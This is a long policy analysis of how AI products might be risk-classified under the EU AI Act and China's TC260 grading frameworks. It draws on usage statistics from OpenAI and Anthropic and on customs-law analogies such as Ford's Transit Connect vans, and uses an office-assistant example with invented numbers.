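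Sellers could reduce this loss by offering a general edition that consistently excludes recruitment and a recruitment edition that has passed the conformity assessment. Both could run on the same code. The general edition's customers would pay nothing towards the assessment, and the charity could still buy a product whose maker had tested it for ranking people. Whether sellers would offer the recruitment edition depends on how many customers would pay for it.

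### Can a provider really set limits?

BSA correctly objects that no provider can technically prevent every foreseeable high-risk use of a general-purpose system. A user who wants to rank applicants can call them "profiles" and ask for the five most promising, and no filter will catch every such request without also blocking harmless ones.

Paragraph 12 requires a provider to state limits on use clearly and repeat them across its own materials, which it fully controls. It does not require technical prevention. BSA's summary of the draft makes the test sound harder than it is by saying that a provider must consistently *prevent* high-risk uses.

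The passage on elections partly supports BSA, because the Commission's examples there concern what a chatbot does. A chatbot that "clearly" replies that it can't give voting advice has a working safeguard in addition to the exclusion in its manual. It is uncertain whether a seller needs something similar for recruitment. Requiring sellers to make a reasonable attempt to have the system refuse would be fair where they can do so cheaply, and it would make an exclusion harder to fake. But if the system had to refuse every time without fail, no seller could exclude the use, and BSA would be right that the test had become one of capability.

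BSA's own proposal, by contrast, is too lenient. It would keep a system out of the high-risk class if the provider presented it as general-purpose and not specifically designed for particular high-risk uses. Almost every general-purpose product fits that description, including one that its provider willingly sells to recruiters. A provider can say that it didn't design a product specifically for ranking people without telling customers not to use it that way.

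### The office assistant in three versions

Suppose first that the seller offers the assistant "for any office task" and excludes nothing. Both conditions of paragraph 12 are met, and ranking applicants is feasible and easy to foresee. The assistant is therefore high-risk, even if no customer has ever uploaded a CV. Once the rules apply, the seller is responsible for the conformity assessment, and the supermarket chain is an ordinary deployer. This is far better for the chain than becoming the provider of software it didn't write.

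In the second version, the seller adds a clause to its terms of service forbidding use in recruitment, but its website shows a manager receiving a "top 5" of applicants and its template library includes a CV scorer. The clause doesn't help the seller, because the rest of the material promotes the forbidden use. An inspector could check this in an afternoon by comparing the terms with the website, much as American customs courts look at a product's advertising and accessories.

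The case is harder to judge if the seller's website has no recruitment examples but promises help "for every team". An authority might find that the slogan undermines the exclusion. It would be fairer to let a specific exclusion prevail over a vague slogan, provided that customers see the exclusion before they buy, and not only deep in the terms.

In the third version, the seller states in its terms, manual, website and sales presentations that customers must not use the assistant to screen, score or rank applicants, or for any other listed use it could serve. The seller explains the limit with examples, removes the CV scorer, and has the assistant decline obvious requests to rank candidates. Under paragraph 12, this assistant stays outside the high-risk class, although its model is unchanged and could rank applicants as well as before. If the chain bypasses the refusal and ranks people anyway,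 it takes on the provider's duties and has no right to the seller's help.

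## Grading several factors together, as China proposes

The supermarket chain's use of the office assistant is risky because the ranking affects who gets a job, the software does most of the sorting by itself, and thousands of people apply. Each factor adds to the risk, so the potential harm would be smaller if a recruiter read every application or if only ten people applied. A class based on one attribute, such as training compute or a listed use, misses most of these differences.

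An alternative is to grade several factors together and base the duties on the combined grade. China has developed this idea in some detail, though mostly in documents that are not yet binding. Its main attraction is that the grade can change when a model is put to a different use, or when the use stays the same but the software gets more freedom to act.

### Three factors and five levels

The scheme comes from TC260, the committee that drafts China's cybersecurity standards under the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's main internet regulator. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0*, from 2024, set out technical and managerial controls for different types of risk. It included grading only as a concept, according to *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, a summary by SESEC, a European project that monitors Chinese standards.

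Version 2.0, released on 15 September 2025, added three factors for grading a risk. The application scenario is where people use the AI and what they use it for. The level of intelligence is how capable the system is and how much it does on its own. The scale of application is how widely people use it. The five risk levels are low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious.

TC260 published a successor on 14 September 2026, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) keeps the same three factors and adds a Chinese word meaning "and so on" after them, so a grader may consider other factors.

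### From factors to a grade

The three factors could be combined in more than one way. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes the grading in version 2.0 as fairly high-level and reports that version 2.0 calls on each sector's regulators to adapt it. A health regulator and a banking regulator could therefore weigh the same factors differently.

TC260 went a little further in a draft practice guide of January 2026. Under the guide, a company planning an AI application first identifies the application's risks. It then judges which of the five levels applies by considering the safety of the setting, the level of intelligence and other matters together. The guide gives no weights or matrix for this step and refers readers to national standards on grading.

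The guide is more definite about what follows from the grade. The supplier that builds and installs the application and the operator that runs it must each have a safety maturity level at least as high as the application's grade. An application graded four, for example, needs a supplier and an operator that have both reached level four. A company that falls short must improve or be replaced.

The national standard on grading is still a draft, dated 15 July 2026. According to China Briefing, a consultancy's news site, it sorts applications by scenario, by intelligence and by task, such as generating content, supporting decisions or controlling something autonomously. The grade then depends on how probable each risk is and how severe its effects would be, and the overall level follows the "highest and strictest" applicable standard. Scale is not one of the three sorting factors, but it could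 still affect probability or severity.

(Comments close on 13 September 2027, according to both China Briefing and Digital Policy Alert's *National Standard on Security Classification and Grading Method for Cybersecurity Technology*. That would be an unusually long consultation. The same day in 2026 was exactly 60 days after publication, so the year may be a mistake.)

The grade depends heavily on what "highest" applies to. Suppose a grader scores each factor from 1 to 5 and either averages the scores or takes the highest. The scores below are invented because no Chinese document gives any for these cases.

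| Deployment | Scenario | Intelligence | Scale | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A small firm ranks job applicants | 4 | 3 | 1 | 2.7 | 4 |
| A bank's 200,000 employees write letters | 1 | 3 | 5 | 3.0 | 5 |

Both methods grade the letters above the ranking, which seems wrong. Taking the highest score is the worse of the two, because a large number of users is enough to put a harmless use in the top level.

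It makes more sense to apply the dominant-attribute rule to risks than to factors. The grader would use the factors to judge how likely and how severe each possible harm is in the deployment being graded, and the worst harm would set the grade. China's approach would then still contain a dominant-attribute rule, even though it considers several factors together.

### What already binds companies

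The frameworks are not law. The official announcement of version 2.0, translated in Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, calls it a technical document that explores methods of grading. The draft standard would probably be recommended rather than mandatory. But China Briefing points out that regulators often use recommended standards as a benchmark when they enforce laws, and that state-owned companies may write them into their tenders.

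China's main binding rules for generative AI are the interim measures of 2023, which cover services that generate text, images, audio, video or similar content for the public in mainland China. They do not cover companies that use generative AI only internally. Article 17 requires providers of services with "public opinion attributes" or the capacity for social mobilisation, most obviously public chatbots, to carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities.

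A business that builds its product on a model someone else has already filed normally follows a lighter procedure. It registers the product with the local branch of the Cyberspace Administration and tells users which filed model it uses. China Briefing reports that more than 700 generative AI models had completed registration by the end of 2025. Intermediaries reportedly charge between 15,000 and 80,000 yuan to handle a filing.

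The technical benchmark for these services is SAMR and SAC's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), a national standard that took effect on 1 November 2025. It followed TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). CSET, the Georgetown University research centre that published the English translations, doubts how far the authorities can enforce the stricter parts of the 2025 standard while competition among Chinese developers is fierce.

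A service either falls under the filing duty or doesn't, depending on its possible influence on the public, so none of this amounts to grading. Sheehan and Singer observe that control over politically sensitive content has been the main motive behind China's binding AI rules. A filed model may have passed every check on its political content and still be bad at ranking job applicants.

Rules for particular kinds of service can also work without grades. In December 2025 the Cyberspace Administration proposed measures for AI that acts like a human companion. The draft on Huanqiu's website would cover products offered to the public in China that simulate human personality, thinking and communication and interact with people emotionally. The measures probably wouldn't cover the office assistant, even if its tone were friendly, unless its seller also offered it to the public as someone to confide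 in.

### A crowd of scales

Sector guidance that could build on the grading is being prepared. *重磅！六大领域 AI 安全标准即将公开征求意见* (2026), a post on the Chinese portal Sina, reports that a TC260 working group voted in July on moving six documents to public comment. The documents cover broadcasting, education, finance, health, emergency management and government services. The group also discussed a mandatory standard for AI agents. Recruitment is not one of the six sectors, so the supermarket chain would have to rely on the general guidance.

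In schools, adapting the grades might involve setting different risk thresholds and entry standards for different classroom settings, as Guo and Feng (2026) propose in *迈向敏捷治理，构建基础教育人工智能应用分类分级治理体系*. This is only a proposal. The binding rule they start from, in force since March 2026, classifies online information that may harm children and forbids generative AI services from pushing it to them, whatever the software's grade.

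A separate industry standard for AI risk management, YD/T 7173-2026, has four levels instead of five. The industry ministry approved it in July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 November. *推动AI强化安全治理能力，行业标准明确可问责性等八大维度* (Song, 2026) gives a small financial loss or some damage to an organisation's reputation as examples of low risk, and a shutdown of its key business or a leak of critical data as examples of severe risk. These examples all concern losses to organisations. If a company graded its recruitment tool by them alone, it might count an unfair ranking as a low risk, because the applicants bear most of the harm.

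In June 2026 Xinhua's website and a government research institute issued a guide to grading assistant-type agents, whose scale is the closest fit for the office assistant. According to Xinhua's announcement, the guide grades these agents from L1 to L5 by how well they withstand threats. L5 is the safest level, whereas level five in TC260's framework is the most dangerous. The guide also sets extra requirements for sensitive fields. In finance, for instance, a person must review any operation that moves money.

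This is confusing, but the guide contains a good idea. A buyer is meant to judge how risky its own use is and then choose an assistant whose safety level matches. The TC260 draft on maturity works similarly. The seller can have its product rated without knowing every customer's plans, and the customer grades the use, which it knows best. Somebody would still have to decide which safety level is good enough for each risk.

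China also grades the intelligence of devices, from L1 (devices that only respond) to L4 (devices that collaborate). In the first published test results, from July 2026, all eleven phones, tablets and other mobile devices were graded L3. This standard doesn't measure risk, but the results suggest a practical problem for any grade that includes intelligence, because the factor hardly distinguishes between current products if nearly all of them get the same score.

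### Who chooses the weights?

Combining factors can make a moral choice look like arithmetic. In the invented example of the small firm and the bank, equal weights put the letters ahead of the ranking by 3.0 to 2.7. If the scenario counts double, the ranking leads by 3.0 to 2.5, although neither deployment has changed. Whoever set the weights has decided how many spoilt letters are as bad as one lost job.

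One reply is to estimate the harm directly instead of weighting factors. AIGI (2025), an Oxford research initiative, recommends numerical estimates of risk wherever possible, as in nuclear safety and aviation. These estimates show what a system might do to people, not just whether it has a dangerous ability, and they show whether a safeguard makes harm less likely or less severe. For some risks, though, the error bars are unacceptably large, and AIGI would then have assessors work through possible scenarios systematically and state the level of risk clearly.

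This helps with bias, which an employer with enough applicants can measure. It helps less with weapons, because nobody has a reliable probability to use in the calculation. Even a regulator who knew exactly how many applicants lose a job unfairly would still have to decide how to compare them with people who lose money through a data leak.

Grading an application by its worst risk avoids weighing harms against each other to get a total, but someone still has to decide which harms belong in level four. This method also ignores how risks add up, so an application with one major risk gets the same grade as one with six.

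The better defence of grading is that the other approaches involve the same judgments but make them harder to see. A legislator who puts recruitment on a high-risk list and leaves out dating has also decided that a job applicant's disappointment matters more than a dater's. Published weights or levels at least let critics challenge specific judgments. That defence doesn't apply to the January guide, which relies on an overall judgment. Unless companies have to publish their reasons, an applicant would find it very hard to challenge the result.

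### A grade that rises with success

Including scale is justified because misuse that is very unlikely among a few users can be almost certain among millions. Suppose one user in a million seeks serious help with a weapon in a given year. Among the 20 employees of a translation agency, the chance of such a request that year is about 1 in 50,000. Among five million users of a popular product, one would expect five requests, and the chance of at least one is above 99 per cent.

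But a grade that depends on scale can change after release, even if the code stays the same. A seller might pass its assessment in January, win a few large customers and be graded a level higher by June. This removes much of the predictability that made a single class attractive. China Briefing warns that altering a live application to lower its grade will cost far more than designing it for a target grade.

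The January guide softens this by tying reassessment to large changes. A company repeats its safety tests every year and after small changes in risk. If the scenario, the level of intelligence or the scale changes markedly, the company must check whether its safety design still works, and go back to planning if it doesn't. The guide doesn't define a marked change. Fixed bands, with several months to comply after crossing into a new one, would give sellers most of the certainty they need.

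Which people to count also depends on the risk. Six recruiters with accounts can rank 20,000 applicants, so the number of people affected is a better measure of the reach of the chain's ranking than the number of users, which badly understates it. The seller's total number of users is more relevant to weapon requests, because those come from users. Signing up a bank adds to that total but doesn't make a small customer's letters riskier.

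### The office assistant at two customers

The translation agency uses the assistant to polish letters to clients. The supermarket chain uses it to rank applicants, and recruiters read only the top five applications for each job. Both use the same model, so the level of intelligence is the same, but the chain leaves more of the decision to the model.

TC260's frameworks and the January guide don't assign a grade to either deployment, so the rest of this calculation is an illustration with invented scores and grade bands. It scores each risk from 1 to 5 for likelihood and for severity, then multiplies the two scores. Products up to 4 count as low, 5 to 8 as moderate, 9 to 12 as considerable, 13 to 19 as major, and 20 or more as extremely serious.

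| Risk | Likelihood | Severity | Product | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency: mistake in a letter | 4 | 1 | 4 | Low |
| Agency: leak of a client's documents | 2 | 3 | 6 | Moderate |
| Chain: unfair ranking | 4 | 4 | 16 | Major |
| Chain: leak of CVs | 2 | 4 | 8 | Moderate |

If each use is graded by its worst risk, the agency's use is moderate and the chain's is major. Under the January guide, the seller and the chain would both need a maturity level of four, while the agency would need only two.

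The grade depends on how the chain works. If recruiters read every application and used the ranking only to decide which to open first, the likelihood that an unfair ranking leads to someone missing out on a job might fall to 2. The product would then be 8, a moderate grade. If the assistant could reject people automatically, the likelihood might rise to 5 and the product to 20, which is extremely serious. A list of uses would put all three arrangements under recruitment.

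The grade also depends on the grader's opinion. Someone who rates the severity of losing a supermarket job as 3 instead of 4 gets a score of 12 for the original arrangement, which lowers the use from major to considerable.

Help with a weapon would have the lowest likelihood and the highest severity for either customer, so multiplying the two gives 5. Under these bands, no deployment of the assistant could be low-risk, even one that only writes birthday cards. A capability class for the model could cover that danger, and the grade for each customer's use could then depend on the risks that the customer can influence.

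In China today, neither customer would have to file anything under the 2023 measures, because neither offers the assistant to the public. Whether the ranking is moderate or major, the chain must still comply with the personal information law when it handles applicants' data. Serious violations can cost up to 50 million yuan or 5 per cent of the previous year's turnover.

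## Does the most common use show where the main risk lies?

Under grading, someone must still judge which of a product's possible harms matters most. The easiest evidence to collect is how often people use the product for each task. If nearly all of the office assistant's customers use it to write letters, a regulator might reasonably start with the harm that letters can do. The American principal-use rule would need similar evidence for a whole class of products. OpenAI and Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, now publish figures on how people use their assistants.

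### What people ask for

The newest figures on ChatGPT use come from version 3.0 of OpenAI Signals, a dataset OpenAI published on 26 October 2026. OpenAI sampled a million requests a month from adults with consumer accounts, from July 2024 to September 2026. A large language model gave each request one of 23 labels, such as translation or computer programming, without any person reading the requests. OpenAI then grouped the labels into seven topics. Rijo (2026), in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*, examined all the files and found large shifts.

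| Share of requests | July 2024 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Practical guidance | 26.1% | 28.1% |
| Writing | 34.1% | 21.4% |
| Images and other media | 2.0% | 8.8% |
| Programming, maths and data analysis | 13.5% | 4.6% |
| Work-related requests, on any topic | 51.6% | 32.2% |

Practical guidance covers how-to advice, tutoring, ideas, and questions about health and fitness. It has been the largest topic in every month since March 2025. A principal-function rule based on these topics would have classified ChatGPT as a writing tool in mid-2024 and an advice tool a year later, only because people's habits had changed.

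Some of the shift probably reflects people moving to other products. The dataset leaves out Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) says Codex is probably drawing technical work away from ChatGPT. The fall in programming requests therefore doesn't show that people write less code with AI.

Anthropic's Economic Index tracks how people use Claude. For the March 2026 edition, Anthropic (2026) sampled a million conversations from Claude.ai, its consumer product, and a million from its API over one week in February. It matched them to tasks in O\*NET, the US government's database of occupations. Coding was the most common use, and 35 per cent of conversations on Claude.ai matched tasks from computing and mathematical occupations.

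For the June edition, Anthropic (2026) sorted conversations into more than 30 categories by what Claude produced. In ordinary chats and Cowork, a product for longer tasks, explanations were the most common output at 17 per cent, followed by documents and reports at 15 per cent and guidance at 11 per cent. All code and technical work combined made up about a sixth.

### The main use depends on the categories

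The two editions of the Economic Index cover different months and partly different products, so coding may really have become less common in chats. But the most common use also depends on how requests are categorised. OpenAI also sorts work requests by job activity, and Rijo (2026) reports in *Americans use ChatGPT at work most to make decisions* that making decisions is the most common activity, at 21.6 per cent of Americans' work requests. A shop manager's question about which supplier to choose could count as practical guidance under one scheme and as making a decision under the other.

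Dividing uses into finer categories also shrinks the share of the most common one. In OpenAI's 2025 study of ChatGPT, editing the user's own text made up 10.6 per cent of messages, translation 4.5 per cent and programming 4.2 per cent, according to forklightning, a Substack newsletter. *The Anthropic Economic Index Report* (Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues, 2026) counted more than 3,000 distinct work tasks on Claude.ai. The ten most common together made up 24 per cent of conversations, falling to 19 per cent by February. An American customs court could still identify the most common task, but that task would account for very little of what people do with the product.

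Business customers use OpenAI's products differently. In OpenAI's *Enterprise signals*, which draws on more than 10 million of their messages, writing is still the most common use of ChatGPT, but coding and the operation of systems or agents make up nearly 75 per cent of messages to OpenAI's agents. Codex produced 64 per cent of the output tokens from Codex and ChatGPT combined for these customers in June 2026, according to OpenAI's *From assistance to execution* (2026). A regulator who counted tokens might therefore find a different main use from one who counted messages.

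The mix of uses also changes with the day of the week and the time of year. Personal use of Claude's chat and Cowork products rises from about 35 per cent of conversations on weekdays to just under half at weekends. On the day before the American tax deadline in April, conversations about tax were eight times as common as on an average day in May. A one-week sample, such as Anthropic's from February, can miss such peaks.

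The June edition's most useful finding for a regulator may be about how closely people supervise the AI. When people write a blog post or article with Claude in chat or Cowork, the median conversation has 13 rounds of back-and-forth. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the median session that produces one has a single human prompt, so a person has had far fewer chances to correct the same kind of output. Similarly, a recruiter who questions a shortlist 13 times runs a different risk from one who asks for five names and sends the invitations, but a count of uses would not show the difference.

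### What the counts leave out

The supermarket chain from earlier sections would probably not appear in the ChatGPT consumer data, because it would have a business account. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) says that the dataset probably underrepresents business and technical use.

The enterprise figures fill only part of this gap. OpenAI reports that the number of recruiting staff who use Codex each week grew 41-fold from February, and that recruiting teams devote 32 per cent of their messages to operating systems and agents. But it doesn't report how many recruiting staff used Codex in February, or how many of those messages were about ranking applicants.

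OpenAI's categories would also hide the ranking of CVs. The classifier labels requests by the capability the user is interested in, following instructions that OpenAI published with the first version of the dataset and reused for the latest. A request to pick the best five of forty CVs might therefore count as data analysis or as a summary. The topic labels do not record what is at stake, so a letter evicting a tenant and a letter declining a dinner invitation can both be "personal writing or communication". There is no label for misuse, so a request for help with a dangerous act would go under something like specific information or how-to advice.

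A rare misuse could disappear from the figures even if it had its own label. OpenAI adds random noise to the figures for privacy and withholds any cell with 100 or fewer weighted requests (Rijo, 2026, *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot*). In a sample of a million requests, 100 is 0.01 per cent. More than a billion people use ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026). If each of them sent only one request a month, a use that made up 0.01 per cent of requests would still involve 100,000 requests a month.

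OpenAI also leaves out people who have deleted their accounts or refused to let it train on their data. *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (OpenAI, 2026) uses a separate sample that excludes banned users too. Excluding them is sensible in a study of how ordinary customers' habits develop, but it removes some of the people a safety regulator would most want to know about.

Outsiders can't easily fill these gaps, because a few AI companies hold most of the data. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) acknowledges that companies' own analyses often address the questions that interest the companies, and that the public datasets lean towards casual use. Anthropic has run a pilot in which three outside research groups designed their own studies of Claude's usage data. A regulator could ask for similar studies that classify uses by who is affected and how badly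 a mistake could hurt them.

### Three meanings of dominant risk

Better data would still not settle which risk is dominant, because "dominant" can mean at least three things here: the harm that happens most often, the harm with the largest expected total, or the worst harm the product could do.

The most frequent harm may not come from the most frequent use. Suppose that 700 of every 1,000 requests are for drafts and 250 are for code, and that 1 in 50 drafts causes a problem, compared with 1 in 10 pieces of code. Drafting then causes 14 problems and coding causes 25. These invented figures show why a regulator needs failure rates as well as usage shares. A count of problems is useful to a seller's support desk, but it is a poor guide for a safety regulator because it gives an awkward letter and a lost job the same weight.

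Expected harm takes account of severity. The assessor multiplies how often each use occurs by the average harm it does, then compares the results. This method comes closest to the AI Act's definition of risk, but it requires a common unit for very different harms.

An assessor who looks only at the worst possible harm doesn't need probabilities, which is useful for dangers such as help with a weapon. But this measure can't distinguish between customers. If the same unrestricted assistant serves a florist and a chemical company, its worst possible use is the same for both.

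### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose people use the office assistant in four ways. The harm weight in the table is the average expected harm from one use, on a scale where an ordinary draft scores 1. The shares and weights are invented.

| Use | Share of uses | Harm weight | Contribution | Share of expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting | 70% | 1 | 0.70 | 5% |
| Coding | 25% | 2 | 0.50 | 4% |
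| Ranking applicants | 4.9% | 50 | 2.45 | 18% |
| Dangerous help | 0.1% | 10,000 | 10.00 | 73% |
| Total | 100% | | 13.65 | 100% |

Each contribution is the share of uses multiplied by the weight, so ranking applicants contributes 0.049 × 50 = 2.45. Each weight is an average over all uses of that kind, including those where nothing goes wrong. A weight of 10,000 for dangerous help could mean that one request in a million contributes to a disaster that scores 10 billion, and the rest do no harm.

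Drafting is by far the most common use but carries about 5 per cent of the expected harm. The rarest use carries about 73 per cent. An official who classified this product by its most common use would therefore miss most of the expected harm.

Dangerous help leads as long as its weight is above 2,450, so the estimate of 10,000 could be four times too high without changing the order. At any lower weight, ranking applicants would lead, not drafting. The choice of weight still matters, because a big enough number can make any rare use look important. But a regulator who goes by usage shares alone in effect gives every use the same weight. For a product that can write a birthday greeting or help to make a weapon, that assumption is much less plausible than any of the numbers in the table.

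Rare uses can also grow without much effect on the usage figures. If dangerous help doubled to 0.2 per cent of uses and displaced only drafting, drafting would still make up 69.9 per cent, but the total expected harm would rise from 13.65 to about 23.65. Some small categories do grow this fast. On Anthropic's API, the share of automated trading and market operations at least doubled between November 2025 and February 2026. That doesn't show that any harm resulted, though mistakes in automated trading can be expensive.

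### How a safeguard changes the answer

Suppose the developer adds a safeguard that removes 99 per cent of the dangerous help. The contribution from that help falls from 10 to 0.1, and the total falls from 13.65 to 3.75. Ranking applicants becomes the dominant risk, at about 65 per cent of the new total, although nobody has changed how they rank applicants. A class based on the dominant risk would have to change too, so the safeguard might move the assistant from a class for dangerous capabilities to one for recruitment tools.

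The safeguard only has to remove about 76 per cent of the harm from dangerous help for ranking applicants to become the dominant risk. However, the share of requests blocked may overstate the share of harm prevented, because the people who get round a filter may be more determined and more skilled than those it stops. If the 1 per cent of requests that got through carried 30 per cent of the original harm, dangerous help would still contribute 3.0 and remain the dominant risk, even though the developer could report that 99 per cent of requests were blocked.

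The total also doesn't show how expected harm differs between customers. It averages 50 per use for a customer who uses the assistant only to rank applicants, almost four times the average for the whole product before the safeguard, and 1 per use for the translation agency, which only polishes letters. The safeguard reduces the product's total by nearly three-quarters but doesn't reduce the expected harm to the ranking customer's applicants.

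Most customers fall somewhere in between. If the supermarket chain used the assistant for leaflets 90 per cent of the time and for ranking applicants 10 per cent of the time, the leaflets would contribute 0.9 to the chain's expected harm and the ranking 5.0. Ranking would account for about 85 per cent of the total, even though a count of the chain's requests would make the assistant look like a tool for writing leaflets.

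### Evidence on rare but serious harm

Personal advice makes up a small share of ChatGPT use but has attracted serious concern. In OpenAI's 2025 study, 1.9 per cent of ChatGPT conversations involved advice on relationships and feelings or personal reflection, according to The Nightly's *ChatGPT’s most searched*, a share OpenAI's researchers called "fairly small". The article also describes growing concern about people who developed potentially harmful thoughts after spending long hours with chatbots. The US Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into chatbots that act as companions and ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, to provide information.

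An inquiry shows that officials think a harm may be serious, but it doesn't show how common the harm is. The 1.9 per cent figure is also hard to compare with it, because a share of messages or conversations is the wrong measure if harm builds up over many hours. In that case, a regulator would want to know how many people have very long exchanges and what happens to them. Some of these exchanges may also begin as homework or a request for advice and be counted under another label.

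Qureshi and colleagues did not count the people who had tried to get help with weapons, so their assessment of ESM3 doesn't give the share or the weight for that use in a table like the one above.

Suppose researchers checked a million requests at random and found no dangerous ones. By a standard statistical rule, they could be 95 per cent confident only that the true rate was below about 3 in a million, which would still allow up to about 3,000 dangerous requests in a billion.

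An automatic classifier can check far more requests than people can, but it makes mistakes. Suppose that 1,000 requests in a million are dangerous and the classifier flags all of them. If it also wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the other 999,000, about half of its flags (999 of 1,999) are false alarms. People would have to review the flagged requests before using the count. They would also need to find out whether the assistant answered, and whether the user could have done anything with the answer.

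The evidence is weakest for the uses that could matter most. A regulator can estimate very precisely what share of requests are for drafting, but only roughly what share are dangerous, even though the expected harm may depend mainly on the dangerous share. This uncertainty is a good reason not to rely on a single figure for total expected harm, but it doesn't make the share of drafting more relevant to safety.

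### When the main use is also the main risk

The most common use carries the most expected harm if no other use is harmful enough to make up for being rarer. In the example, drafting is about 14 times as common as ranking applicants and 700 times as common as dangerous help. Drafting would therefore carry the most expected harm only if, per use, ranking were less than about 14 times as harmful as drafting and dangerous help were less than 700 times as harmful.

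The most common use of a narrow product often shows where its main risk lies. Software that only sorts CVs has one main use, and nearly all its risk comes from that use. A translation tool may have thousands of uses, but if the stakes are roughly similar, the most common one is a fair guide. The stakes are higher when a hospital uses the tool to translate dosage instructions. The most common use can also show the main risk for one customer, such as an employer who only ranks applicants, without showing it for the product as a whole.

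Usage shares can't establish that the condition holds for a broad assistant. The EU's top court refused to presume that the largest component of a gas mixture gave the mixture its character. There is even less reason to presume that an assistant's largest use is the source of its main risk, because its uses, unlike the gas's components, aren't measured in the same unit.

A provider can bring the main use and the main risk closer together. Suppose the seller of the office assistant forbids the ranking of applicants and has the assistant decline obvious requests for it, so that ranking falls from 4.9 to 1 per cent of the original number of uses. The developer keeps the safeguard that removes 99 per cent of the dangerous help. Drafting still contributes 0.70 and coding 0.50, but ranking now contributes only 0.50 and dangerous help 0.10. Drafting is now the main risk as well as the main use,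 with about 39 per cent of a much smaller total risk. An official could then classify the assistant as a drafting tool with some justification, as long as the restrictions worked.

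## Can declared purposes be trusted, and do classifiers agree?

Restrictions on the office assistant can make its main risk come from its main use only if they are real. An official who classifies the product relies largely on the seller's description, and the milder class saves the seller money. Two honest officials may also read the same description differently. Customs authorities have dealt with both problems for decades. The AI Act's high-risk duties have not yet started, so the best evidence still comes from trade.

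### Vans with temporary rear seats

In 2009 Ford began shipping its Transit Connect vans from Turkey to the United States. The duty was 2.5 per cent on vehicles "principally designed for the transport of persons" and 25 per cent on vehicles for the transport of goods. On a van declared at a hypothetical $20,000, the duty would be $500 or $5,000.

The Federal Circuit's *Ford Motor Company v. United States* (2019) describes vans that all arrived at port with a second row of seats. Ford sold one version as a passenger wagon and the other as a two-seat delivery van. Before the delivery vans left the port, workers unbolted the rear seats, which took less than a minute, then fixed a steel panel over the footwell and laid a cargo mat on top. These seats had no headrests and a cheaper fabric than those in the wagon. Before it built the vans, Ford had already hired a contractor to discard the seats.

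Ford won the first round in 2017, when the Court of International Trade decided *Ford Motor Co. v. United States*. The judge classified the van by its condition on arrival, so the seat counted even though it was cheap and was removed after customs clearance. Importers may legally design a product to attract a lower duty, which trade lawyers call tariff engineering, and the judge thought Ford had done only that.

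The appeal judges reversed this decision in 2019. They accepted that the chassis, engine and side doors resembled those of a passenger car, but held that "principally designed" refers to what the maker chiefly intended, so a court must also consider intended use. They relied on Ford's brochures, which offered the van with 129.6 cubic feet of cargo space and no rear seats, and on its market research, which had found that the van had "little appeal as a personal use vehicle". The 25 per cent duty therefore applied. The judges did not decide whether the seats were also a "disguise or artifice", as the government claimed.

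The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2020 (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, *Ford Motor Co. v. United States*, 2020). In March 2024 Ford agreed to pay $365 million to settle allegations that it had misclassified and undervalued its vans. More than 160,000 vans were imported, according to UPI (2024). Nobody has determined whether Ford was liable (Justice Department, *Ford Motor Company Agrees to Pay $365M to Settle Customs Civil Penalty*).

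The appeal ruling shows how to test a declared purpose without guessing at private intentions. The judges compared Ford's customs declaration with what Ford had told its customers, planners and contractor. An authority could test the office assistant the same way. The Commission's draft rule on bare exclusions already covers sales materials, but a seller's internal market research would also be useful. If the seller ships the assistant with its CV scorer switched off, and a partner company switches it on for nearly every customer the next day, the scorer is much like Ford's rear seat.

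The comparison has limits. Ford knew what would happen to every delivery van because it had arranged it, while the seller of an assistant often doesn't know what its customers do with it. Ford's seats were also of no use to the people who bought the vans, whereas a provider that really removes a ranking function to avoid the high-risk class has made its product safer for job applicants. An authority should check whether the change is real, and shouldn't treat the wish for a milder class as a sign of bad faith.

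### What trade records show about false declarations

A court case can't show how common misdeclaration is. Fisman and Wei (2003), in *Tax Rates and Tax Evasion*, found an indirect way to measure it. Goods sent from Hong Kong to China appear in two sets of records, as Hong Kong's exports and as China's imports, and importers have a tax reason to distort only the second. For 1,663 products in 1998, the economists calculated an evasion gap:

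gap = log(exports recorded by Hong Kong) − log(imports recorded by China)

If declarations were honest and records perfect, the gap would be zero. It was about 3 per cent larger for each extra percentage point of tariff and value-added tax. The ratio of recorded exports to recorded imports was therefore about a third higher for a product taxed ten points more heavily than another.

To test whether importers were using false labels, Fisman and Wei accounted for the average tax on similar products, defined as the others under the same four-digit heading. Among products taxed at the same rate, the gap was larger when similar products were taxed less, which is when a false label saves the most money. Without this adjustment, the gap in quantities showed no clear link to the tax rate. These results suggest that many of the missing goods crossed the border openly under another name.

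In 1996, for example, China's highest and lowest tax rates within a four-digit furniture heading differed by 20 percentage points on average, and the gap was 64 per cent higher for the items with the highest rates. When China introduced uniform furniture taxes in 1997, the difference in gaps shrank to about 3 per cent.

The data are noisy, partly because Chinese officials recorded some goods that had only passed through Hong Kong as originating there. But the same tax applied to both kinds of goods, so this error shouldn't produce a link between the gap and the tax rate. The link disappeared for products that were fully exempt from tariffs, as one would expect if importers were responding to the money they could save.

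Mengistu and Molla (2023), in *Tax evasion and missing imports*, found the same kind of behaviour in Ethiopia, where importers evaded more when taxes rose, partly by declaring goods as similar ones with lower taxes. The pattern appeared only when the researchers used the tax rate importers faced in practice instead of the official one. This suggests that AI providers would have little reason to avoid a strict class that nobody enforces.

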